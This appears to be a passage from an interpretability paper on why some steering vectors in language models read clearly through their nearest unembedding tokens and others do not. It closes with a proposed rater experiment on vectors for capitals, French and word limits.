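The vectors for caution and machine-written style suggest that a vector reads clearly when particular words are associated with its behaviour. The composition token and the vector for the function 3x + 2 also fit this pattern. The vectors for Tokyo and backtracking don't. The backtracking vector made a model write "wait" more often without directly favouring that word. The vector computed from "even" and "odd" is another exception, because both are ordinary words but it ranked its target below thousands of unrelated tokens.

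For a vector to read clearly, its concept must have words, and the model must also represent that concept, at the layer where the vector enters, in a direction similar to those words' rows in W_U. The caution vector seems to meet this second condition near the middle of Gemma 3, although it was trained to affect which option the model chooses, not to make it write "cautious". In that case, the words describe the concept behind the choice but don't show how later layers use caution to select a particular option.

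"Procedure" is also too broad a category. Writing in capitals is a procedure, but tokens in capitals have their own rows in W_U, and Bloom and Lin found a GPT-2 feature that raised the logits of such tokens generally. A fixed vector could make a model write in capitals by favouring those tokens at every position, and they would appear in its token list. With a limit of 50 words, however, the right next token depends on how much the model has already written. A fixed vector can enforce that limit only if later layers combine it with some estimate of the length so far. Following two instructions at once is also difficult for a fixed vector, because what the model should write depends on what the instructions are.

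The behaviours Radevski and colleagues study would suit a test of this, but they describe nearest tokens only for the language, length and composition tokens. Someone could train steering vectors for capitals, French and a word limit at the same late layer, starting each from zero, and show raters the token lists without saying which vector each came from. If the argument above is right, the raters should recognise capitals and French but not the word limit. The word-limit vector might still promote full stops and the token that ends an answer. Its list would then show one way the vector shortens the text, but not whether the limit was 50 words or 90.
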